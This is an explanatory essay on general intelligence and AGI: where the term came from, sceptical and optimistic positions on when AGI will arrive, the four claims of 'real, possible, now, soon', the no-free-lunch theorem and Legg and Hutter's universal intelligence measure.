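# General intelligence, current AI and the timing of AGI

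## General intelligence, AGI and the sceptic's position

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example. Researchers dispute the term's exact meaning, and some doubt that it refers to any single thing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. For most of its history, the field of AI produced narrow AI, which performs well on one kind of task but cannot transfer the skill to others.

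Here, an AGI sceptic is someone who doubts that AGI exists now or will exist soon. A sceptic may or may not think AGI is possible, but many do. A sceptic can consistently believe that general intelligence is real and that a machine could have it, but that no machine has it today or will in the next few years.

### Narrow and general

A chess engine would win every game against a person who learned chess at ten, cooking at twenty and law at thirty, but it has no way even to begin cooking. Its program represents boards, searches ahead through possible moves and ranks the results, and none of that applies to cooking. The person is bad at each new thing at first but improves, partly by reusing reading, patience and the habit of asking what the other side will do next. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was still narrow in this sense.

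The example mixes the breadth of a system's abilities with their level, which people often confuse. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely string sentences together but were, on Musser's account, already general. When a machine beats the best human at something, that is therefore evidence of its level of ability but little evidence of its breadth. Likewise, a system that does a thousand different things badly is broad but not very good yet.

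### Language models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most current arguments about AGI concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. The engineers repeat this step across text from much of the internet. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

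Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting text is special, though it sounds as narrow as playing chess, because doing it well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. Grammar is enough to predict that an adjective will follow "she left the milk out for a week, so it had gone", but predicting "sour" requires knowing about milk. Agüera y Arcas also suggests that mastering language makes everything else possible. Musser points out that humans are a poor guide here, because people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and other abilities are not separable in this way in language models.

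A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. It might be five hundred exam questions with an answer key, or a collection of broken programs with automatic tests that check each repair. The score is typically the share of tasks that the system gets right. Once the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. Saturating a benchmark shows only that a system does well on those tasks, as a calculator would on any test of arithmetic.

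The third piece of equipment is the harness, the software around a model during a test. A bare language model only takes in text and puts out text. A harness can give the model a task, run code the model requests, paste the result back into its input, and repeat this for hours, saving notes along the way. The harness therefore determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use, and the same model may score very differently in two different harnesses. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, is old-fashioned symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules that programmers write by hand, and that it accounts for most of the progress of the last couple of years. Whether or not that share is right, a claim that current AI has, or lacks, general intelligence could be about the network alone or about the network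 plus its harness, and evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud worried that a military able to replace people would remove a restraint on war, because people get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into pointless fights. Gubrud's definition of advanced AGI follows from that concern. It covers systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. They would not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud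 thought such systems might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century, and guessed that they would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and develop through unexpected forms, without passing through a stage of exact human equivalence.

The people who made the term famous had not seen that paper. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread it, gives the history in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's short history of the term gives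 2007. A few years afterwards, someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use of the term.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured an existing term, "strong AI". Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for a system like Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a different idea, which he credits to John Searle, that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should take it to have one. "AGI" avoided this philosophical meaning and had a pleasing echo of the g factor, the single statistical factor behind much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. But Goertzel had doubts about "AGI" too, because no real system will ever be totally general. Every one, he wrote, will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

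The term AGI had two meanings from the start. Gubrud's test is whether a machine can take over human work, while Goertzel and Legg wanted a name for systems with broad abilities, in contrast to the narrow systems of the time. A machine could pass one test and fail the other. It might replace most office staff but be very bad at learning anything new, or it might be able to learn almost anything, but too slowly to be useful to an army. Much of today's disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from these different meanings.

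The later history made matters worse. In the 1990s, when AI had little funding and a poor reputation, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was treated as "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser. A small group of researchers who still wanted to build them used the term "AGI" for their work, and they have held an annual conference under that name since 2008. Companies then took up the term, and it now influences trillions of dollars of investment. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people who say "AGI" today mean something far above the human level, or else consciousness. By September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that its model Astra might already be AGI or close to it. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found it fast and useful but without a creative spark. Although he spread the term, he is sceptical that current AI is AGI, but he has never doubted that machines will get there.

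### The older sceptics

Doubts about AGI are as old as the term, but later summaries tend to blur what the early sceptics doubted. The best-known remark comes from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published it in *The Singularity* (2008), a special issue that included short answers from ten prominent scientists, technologists and commentators. Hofstadter said "It might happen someday," but he thought the enthusiasts underrated how complex life and intelligence are, and he doubted that it would come "in the next couple of centuries".

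The magazine's subject was the technological singularity, a scenario in which machines smarter than humans design still smarter machines, generation after generation, within weeks or days. The discussion site LessWrong quotes Hofstadter's remark on its reference page about AGI scepticism, as though he had been asked about AGI. AGI is at most the first step in the singularity scenario, and a person could expect that step and reject the rest. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, did so in the same issue, predicting machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quite soon, but "no runaway growth in intelligence". LessWrong also lists the computer designer Gordon Bell as an AGI sceptic, but Bell told the magazine that he basically supported the idea of a singularity and just had trouble seeing the steps that would lead to it. A blog post that summarised the issue at the time, also titled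 *The Singularity* (2008), counted three of the ten as expecting a singularity within seventy years. That figure is sometimes useful as a gauge of opinion in 2008, but it isn't a poll on AGI.

Hofstadter was also a sceptic about AGI, specifically about its date. In a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had always thought computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but had expected this to be hundreds of years away. He had programmed around 1960, when a single typing error could wreck a program, and getting anything so rigid to behave fluidly seemed an almost infinitely remote goal. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov, other programs beat the best Go players, machine translation got good, and chatbots began answering hard questions in ordinary language. By 2023 he was torn between estimates of five and twenty years.

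Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. He extrapolated his original estimate of centuries from how computers felt to use when he was young, and it lost its basis when computers changed. His new figures have no better foundation, and he told Kim that he has no way of knowing. A few surprises moved a thoughtful expert's estimate by a factor of ten or more. This mostly shows that anyone's gut feeling about the date is worth little, whether it is early or late.

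Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the position a more careful form in the IEEE Spectrum issue. He argued that people are machines, so in principle we should be able to build something that does what we do, and that one day we will create an AGI. He strongly suspected that this would not happen before 2030. A true AGI, he said, would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Getting there might take ten years or a hundred. Each of these requirements can be checked as machines change, and they include manual dexterity, which many later definitions of AGI leave out.

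In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the writer Michael Shermer put AI that matches human intelligence centuries away, and distrusted any prophet who predicts a great event within their own lifetime. That is a fair reason to scrutinise the forecaster, but it doesn't show that such AI is far off, since it would count against every near date, including a correct one. In an earlier version of its page, LessWrong summarised what it took to be the typical sceptical argument, that AGI is possible in principle but researchers are no closer to understanding how to build it, despite great strides in narrow AI. This argument does concern the machines, but it rests on a premise about the state of the field in a particular year, and nobody can apply it to 2026 without checking that premise again.

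The nearest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading researchers, and AAAI asked them to consider topics including the timing of possible AI successes and the prospect of "human-level" abilities. The panel's chairs reported its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, about a coming singularity, and about any large-scale loss of control. It thought the public should be told that such outcomes were unlikely. The panellists agreed that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some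 also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

The interim report gives no date for AGI and doesn't call AGI impossible. It reflects the mood of a field whose members, as Horvitz and Selman note, openly found their own progress a bit disappointing. About five years later, in the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds and now saw human-level AI approaching, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. He added that the field had not predicted the advance in neural networks behind this, and that many researchers had given up on the approach.

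Progress on benchmarks would not directly settle doubts about whether AGI is possible. The physicist Roger Penrose has conjectured that consciousness depends on an undiscovered quantum theory of gravity, in which case an ordinary computer could not be conscious. The neuroscientist Christof Koch replied in IEEE Spectrum that there is no compelling evidence that brains exploit such quantum effects. In the same issue, the neurobiologist Steven Rose rejected the idea that a human psyche is a set of algorithms that could be lifted out of the body and run on silicon. Penrose's and Rose's objections concern conscious machines or copies of human minds. They count against AGI only if general intelligence requires consciousness or a human kind of self, a requirement that Gubrud's 1997 definition ruled out. Someone who accepts that requirement has a reason to think AGI will never arrive. Hofstadter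 thought that machines could in principle rival human intelligence, and Brooks expected them to be conscious as well, so their doubts were about when AGI would arrive.

The question is whether a person can reasonably go on saying "real, possible, but not yet and not soon" about the AI systems of late 2026. That phrase combines several claims, which need separating first because evidence against one often doesn't affect the others. The next issue is whether general intelligence exists at all, since if it doesn't, there is nothing for a machine to have or lack. One can then compare current systems with the proposed standards and ask what, if anything, they are missing. The last issue is dates, which depend on how fast the length of task that AI can complete is growing, whether gains on benchmarks turn up in real work, and how far a forecaster may extrapolate either trend.

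## Four claims to keep apart

A sceptic who calls general intelligence "real, possible, but not yet and not soon" is answering four questions at once. Written out as claims, they are:

1. Real: general intelligence exists, and humans are the example.
2. Possible: a machine could have it.
3. Now: some current AI system has it.
4. Soon: some AI system will have it by a stated date.

The last claim needs the date, because without it nobody could ever show that "soon" was wrong. The end of 2030 is one example. If a system already had general intelligence, it would meet that deadline too, so "soon" here means "by then at the latest".

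### Which claims imply which

Read this way, the stronger claims imply the weaker ones. If a current system has general intelligence, then some system will have it by 2030. If some system will have it by 2030, then a machine could have it. And since AGI means general intelligence at about the human level, a machine could have it only if humans do, because otherwise there would be no human level to match. The reverse implications don't hold. Humans might have general intelligence even if machines never can, or machines might be capable of it in principle but still be centuries away from having it.

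Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, but the nesting rules out eleven of them. The remaining five are no to everything, yes to "real" alone, yes to "real" and "possible", yes to everything except "now", and yes to everything. The nesting also limits degrees of belief. Whatever the evidence, it is inconsistent to give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance but give only a 50% chance that AGI is possible at all.

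People hold most of these combinations. The philosopher Barry Smith accepts that humans have general intelligence but denies that a computer could have it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), he and Jobst Landgrebe argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer. Yarrow, a writer on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, takes the standard sceptical view that AGI does not exist yet and is not close.

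Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepts every claim except that AGI is already here. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google colleague, he said that today's systems aren't close to AGI because they lack true creativity and can still fail at elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question. Yet by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal profile.

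Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig accept all four claims. Their 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argues that the chatbots of that year had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a Nature commentary by four authors, two of them philosophers, which concludes that by reasonable standards we already have generally intelligent machines.

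Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, uses "general" to mean able to solve every problem, and he thinks nothing could do that. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he therefore says that human intelligence "is not general at all", but also that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will some day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The first statement is a no to "real" and the second sounds like a yes to "possible", so he can appear to hold one of the eleven impossible combinations. If "human-level intelligence" replaces "general intelligence" in all four claims, he says yes to "real" and "possible", no to "now", and gives no date.

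The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna don't fit the scheme, because they reject the term "AGI". They explain why in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025).

| Who | Real? | Possible? | Now? | Soon? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Not if "general" means "solves everything" | Yes, at the human level | No | No date given | LeCun and Manyika: a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing |
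| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, around 2028 or 2029 | Kanchwala: AGI two to three years from October 2026 |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already here | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude have the most important parts |
| Yarrow | Yes | Yes, after new discoveries | No | No | An EA Forum post of April 2025: no AGI on 1 January 2030, and none imminent |
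| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Term too vague | Term too vague | Term too vague | No | Hanna and Bender: "AGI" names no particular imminent technology |
| Barry Smith | Yes | No, not on a computer | No | No | Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model the brain well enough to run it on a computer |

### Rejecting the term

Part of Bender and Hanna's case is that definitions of AGI clash badly. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does most economically valuable work better than people can. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has spent heavily on AI, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a much more exact test, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit.

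The rest of Hanna and Bender's argument is about motive. They think people use "AGI" to evoke awesome power, as they once used "AI" before marketing weakened that word through overuse. They argue that the promise of AGI helps executives raise money and avoid accountability, and that it helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed. They advise asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI which social or political problem that person wants to hide. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2023 episode of their podcast, made a similar complaint and called the case that AGI had already arrived "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

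They are right that some of these definitions are bad. The profit test doesn't measure how broad or how advanced a system's abilities are. A company could pass it with a narrow product that sold well, and a fully general system would fail it if its makers gave it away.

Still, a word with several meanings isn't meaningless. Gubrud's 1997 definition is clear enough to apply, and OpenAI's could be applied with some work, by listing the jobs and checking them. When definitions conflict, a speaker can say which one they are using. Bender and Hanna write that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", but that denial would be meaningless if the term were. They presumably mean that nothing meeting any of the usual definitions was close in June 2025, which is a factual claim that evidence can count for or against. The motives they describe don't make an executive's forecast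 false, but they are a good reason to check it against other evidence, since someone who profits from AGI being near would announce that it was near whether or not it was.

### The brain as an existence proof

The usual argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain, described in Hassabis and Manyika's conversation as the "only existence proof" we have that general intelligence is possible. The argument is that humans have general intelligence, that it comes from the brain, which is a physical object, and that whatever one physical object can do, people could in principle build another to do. If so, a machine could have general intelligence.

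The brain's existence proves only the first step. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, asserted something close to the second in a 1956 report, calling human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Most scientists would agree with him, but people who think the mind is something more than the body would not, so they would not accept the rest of the argument.

Landgrebe and Smith object to the third step, at least where the machine is a computer. Hassabis has a theoretical answer. He sees the brain as an approximation to a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described, so in theory it could learn anything a computer can compute. He also suspects that ordinary computers can model most natural systems. But he presents this as a conjecture and acknowledges that physicists generally assume ordinary computers can't model quantum systems, so it gives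 his answer little support so far.

A more practical answer is that engineers can match what an organ does without modelling the organ. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, and in the body it settles into the right one within milliseconds. AlphaFold predicts a new structure in seconds, without trying every shape, by using patterns it learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out. Smith could reply that most of human life, unlike a protein, has no right answer to learn from. Chatbots that cope with open-ended conversation have weakened that reply since 2022 but haven't refuted it. The argument as a whole strongly supports the claim that AGI is possible, and a careful reader could come away 90% or 99.9% sure of it.

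The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, but it is almost no evidence that AGI will arrive soon, because it was just as good a proof in 1956 as it is in 2026. Similarly, birds were proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible for as long as people had watched them, but the Wright brothers didn't fly until 1903.

The brain uses about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently need a power station's worth of electricity. That figure puts an upper bound on the power general intelligence requires, but we can't infer from it how long people will take to find a working design. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, but engineers don't search the way evolution does, and nobody knows how to convert one timescale into the other.

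### How much possibility adds to a forecast

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument about brains can change a forecast. The chance of AGI by a given date is the product of two numbers:

P(AGI by 2030) = P(AGI is possible) × P(AGI by 2030, given that it is possible)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI is possible and thinks that, if it is, there is a 10% chance of it arriving by 2030. Their forecast for AGI by 2030 is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the existence-proof argument raises their confidence that AGI is possible to 99.9%, the forecast becomes 0.999 × 0.1, or 9.99%. Even certainty would raise it only to 10%. But if they stay 90% sure that AGI is possible, and evidence about engineering raises their estimate of the chance that a possible AGI arrives by 2030 from 10% to 30%, the forecast triples to 27%.

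Whether AGI is possible matters a great deal to the forecast of someone who strongly doubts it. If a follower of Landgrebe and Smith went from 5% to 99.9% confident that AGI is possible, the same forecast would rise from 0.5% to about 10%. But LeCun, Hassabis and Yarrow already accept that AGI is possible, so none of them can change another's date much with arguments about brains.

The calculation assumes that the 10% stays fixed as confidence that AGI is possible rises. That is fair for the brain argument, which gives no evidence about engineering. A half-working machine would be different, because it would be a reason to raise both numbers.

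### Four bad inferences

People often treat the claim that AGI is possible as evidence that it will come soon. Asked why AGI should arrive by 2030, they answer that brains are only machines, so it is just a matter of time. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect AGI by 2030. A quick test is whether the answer would have worked equally well in 1956. LeCun keeps the two claims separate. He is certain that machines will match humans, and just as firm that research labs don't yet have all the main ideas they need.

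Sceptics are more prone to the opposite mistake of treating "not yet" as "far off". *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Hassabis told a Davos audience in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Yet in the same week he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected it around 2030, give or take a year, and by October his estimate was two or three years. Kahn also presents Hassabis as agreeing with LeCun that large language models aren't a path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis told Manyika he had no doubt that foundation models, the broad class that includes them, would form the backbone of any future AGI, perhaps with a few more breakthroughs.

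The EA Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* presents it as remarkable that Hassabis listed several missing abilities and then immediately said AGI was "probably three to five years away". The two statements are compatible, because missing abilities don't always take a long time to develop. The post also objects that many such predictions have passed without coming true, which is a better objection because it concerns forecasters' track record.

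Estimating how long it will take to build what current AI lacks requires a rate of progress, which can't be determined from AI's abilities at a single moment. When DeepMind first tried to train a program to play the video game Pong, it couldn't win a single point for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though it may have been only two. He wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then many points, then whole games. But this project succeeded, while many others never got past zero, so we can't tell from a score of zero whether progress will follow.

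The mistake of treating "soon" as "now" is easiest to spot in people's plans. At Davos, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. A manager who cut the team a month later would be acting as if AI could already do the work, with evidence at most that it soon would. Hanna and Bender report that Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, dismissed concern about AI's own carbon emissions on the grounds that AGI will fix the climate. Even if AGI does fix the climate, the emissions will come first. Asking which named system can do the job today usually exposes the mistake.

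Finally, AI can have a large impact without being AGI, though some people assume that it can't. Saying that a machine isn't truly intelligent therefore doesn't answer a question about its effect on jobs or medicine. AlphaFold is a specialised system, and Hassabis said at Stanford that three million researchers in 190 countries use it. LeCun's example is automatic emergency braking, another specialised system, which relies on neural networks that recognise images. He credits it with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. The consulting company Cognizant has estimated that existing AI could unlock about $4.5 trillion in US labour productivity. That figure deserves some suspicion because Cognizant sells help with that kind of project, but it doesn't depend on AGI.

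### Changing the definition between claims

All of this assumes that "general intelligence" means the same thing in each claim. In public debate its meaning often shifts, so people can appear to agree when they don't.

Hassabis and Amodei have both given timelines of two to three years, but Kanchwala notes that their definitions differ. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, up to and including Einstein's. He suggests training a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Amodei's phrase was "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", and a system could satisfy that and still fail the Einstein test. They also spoke at different times. Amodei's window, counted from January 2025, runs from early 2027 to early 2028, while Hassabis's, counted from October 2026, runs from late 2028 to late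 2029.

Different definitions can also create disagreements. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an interviewer he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" AGI and were moving on to superintelligence. When the same interviewer put this to Hassabis, in a conversation that CMSWire published, he replied "absolutely not" and objected to AGI becoming a marketing term. If Altman meant systems that do most valuable work and Hassabis meant systems with every human ability, including the rarest, both could be right about the same machine. They may well disagree about the machine too, but we can't tell from this exchange. The Decoder covered a similar public argument between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 over whether general intelligence exists.

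One person can make the same switch within a single argument. An enthusiast might say that a child has general intelligence because she can learn many things, that chatbots have it too because they can do many things, and that machines able to do every human job must therefore be almost here. "General" means breadth in the first two steps but breadth plus expert skill in the third.

Sceptics raise the standard only for machines. They count ordinary people as generally intelligent but say no machine will qualify until it discovers something like general relativity, a test almost no human being would pass. Hassabis can use this test consistently because he is asking what the human brain's architecture can do across the whole species, including Einstein. But "real" general intelligence is then defined by what humanity as a whole can do, and a machine that fails the test may still match any particular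 person.

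## Whether general intelligence exists

On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reported. Hassabis wrote that human brains are "extremely general".

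LeCun denies that general intelligence exists. A sceptic who says that it exists but that machines don't have it yet must therefore disagree with him about at least one sense of the phrase.

### Carlsen and the chess program

LeCun's main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because playing well means searching a huge tree of possible moves, and human brains lack the memory and speed for that. Hassabis accepted that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has limited memory and time for each move. But he was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

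Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues turned his side of the argument into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, who are all bad at it, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They add that many animals do things that humans can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

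Computers play chess far better than people can, which shows that human ability at one task has a low ceiling. It doesn't show that people can learn only a narrow range of tasks. Someone who becomes a passable chess player and then takes up the violin has breadth, even if a computer would easily beat them at chess. Evidence against human breadth would have to come from learnable tasks that people can't learn at all. Echolocation isn't such a task, because some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening, though bats do it much better.

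The paper's stronger claim is that humans adapt well only to the kinds of tasks they evolved to handle. Reading is a difficult case for that claim. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that mathematics, writing and scientific reasoning all appeared after the human brain had stopped evolving substantially. LeCun's side could answer that reading reuses vision and speech, which did evolve. That is probably true, but using old abilities for new tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

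Hassabis's theoretical argument, that the brain is roughly a Turing machine and so could learn anything computable, is weaker than his historical one. With enough time and memory, a laptop can run any program too, but a laptop with nothing installed isn't intelligent. Being able to run any program is much easier than finding the right one. At most, the argument shows that humans are general in the same sense as a laptop. Goldfeder and colleagues also rightly reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention.

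### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to stop aiming at AGI. They say a good definition of its goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that seven existing definitions each fail at least one of these criteria. They argue that definitions covering every computable task are infeasible, while those covering only what humans can do are inconsistent because they call that range of tasks general when it isn't. They also say the definition in OpenAI's charter isn't measurable, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

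Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

The distinction between what a system can learn and what it can already do is helpful. But the proposal drops the word "general" while raising the requirement, since a system that could learn to beat humans at any human task would be more general than any person who has ever lived. It also doesn't solve the measurement problem it was meant to solve. Nobody can time a system on every possible new skill, so someone has to choose a sample, and the paper deliberately leaves open which tasks count as useful.

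The paper also argues that specialized systems outperform general ones. With fixed resources, a system built only to predict protein structures will probably predict them better than one that also folds laundry. This is a good reason to build specialized systems in some cases, but it has no bearing on whether general intelligence exists, just as the existence of general practitioners doesn't depend on their being as good at surgery as surgeons.

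### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning from examples. A case with three berries is enough to explain it.

Berries A, B and C are each either safe (0) or poisonous (1), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. A learner finds out whether A and B are safe and has to guess whether C is. One simple method, Repeat, is to guess that C is the same as B. Another, Switch, is to guess that C is the opposite of B.

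| A | B | C (hidden) | Repeat guesses | Switch guesses | Which is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |

Each method is right in four of the eight worlds, and no other method could do better. After the learner has seen A and B, two worlds remain possible, and they differ only in C, so any guess about C is right in one and wrong in the other. This holds for each of the four possible pairs of labels for A and B, which gives four right answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer with the general result that every learner averages exactly 50% on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no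 problems.

No learner can be the best in every possible world, because its gains in some worlds are offset by losses in others. If "general intelligence" means being good at every problem, LeCun is right that it can't exist.

But the 50% depends on giving all eight worlds the same weight. If the berries come from one bush, and berries on the same bush are usually alike, the all-safe and all-poisonous worlds might have a 40% chance each, with the other six sharing the remaining 20% equally. Repeat would then be right about 87% of the time, and Switch about 13%.

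Repeat relies on the rule that things will probably go on as they have so far, which also works for mushrooms, tomorrow's weather and a neighbour's moods. The theorem doesn't rule out a learner with a few dozen rules like this, which could do well at a very wide range of tasks as long as the world is regular in the ways the rules assume.

Wolpert himself, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), warns against reading the theorems as advocating equal weights on all problems, which he uses as a tool for proving other things. A related theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best option. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that it holds exactly when the set of problems includes every reshuffling of each problem in it, all equally likely. If the task is to find the highest point in a mountain range, the set must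 also include every scrambled version of the range, in which a peak is as likely to stand next to a pit as next to a slope. Real collections of problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

Goldfeder and colleagues add their own version of the argument, which is that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks gives each one almost nothing. That would follow if every task needed its own share, but learning one task can reduce the effort needed for another, as when someone who has learned Spanish goes on to learn Italian. The paper acknowledges that related tasks can help each other during training, and that others interfere. How often each happens can't be derived from the theorem and has to be measured in experiments.

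They also say, correctly, that humans can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems, but this objection is weaker than it seems. For example, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Almost none of these sortings follows any rule shorter than a full list of the answers. No learner can learn such a sorting from examples, so failing to do so doesn't make humans more specialised than some other possible learner.

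Hassabis accepts the theorem too. He wrote that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning. He and LeCun agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a learner has to cope with patternless worlds to be called "general".

### Legg and Hutter's measure

If equal weights cause the trouble, one can try other weights. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, did this with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

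Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from the history of what it has seen and done.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
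- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its program. An environment that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the total.

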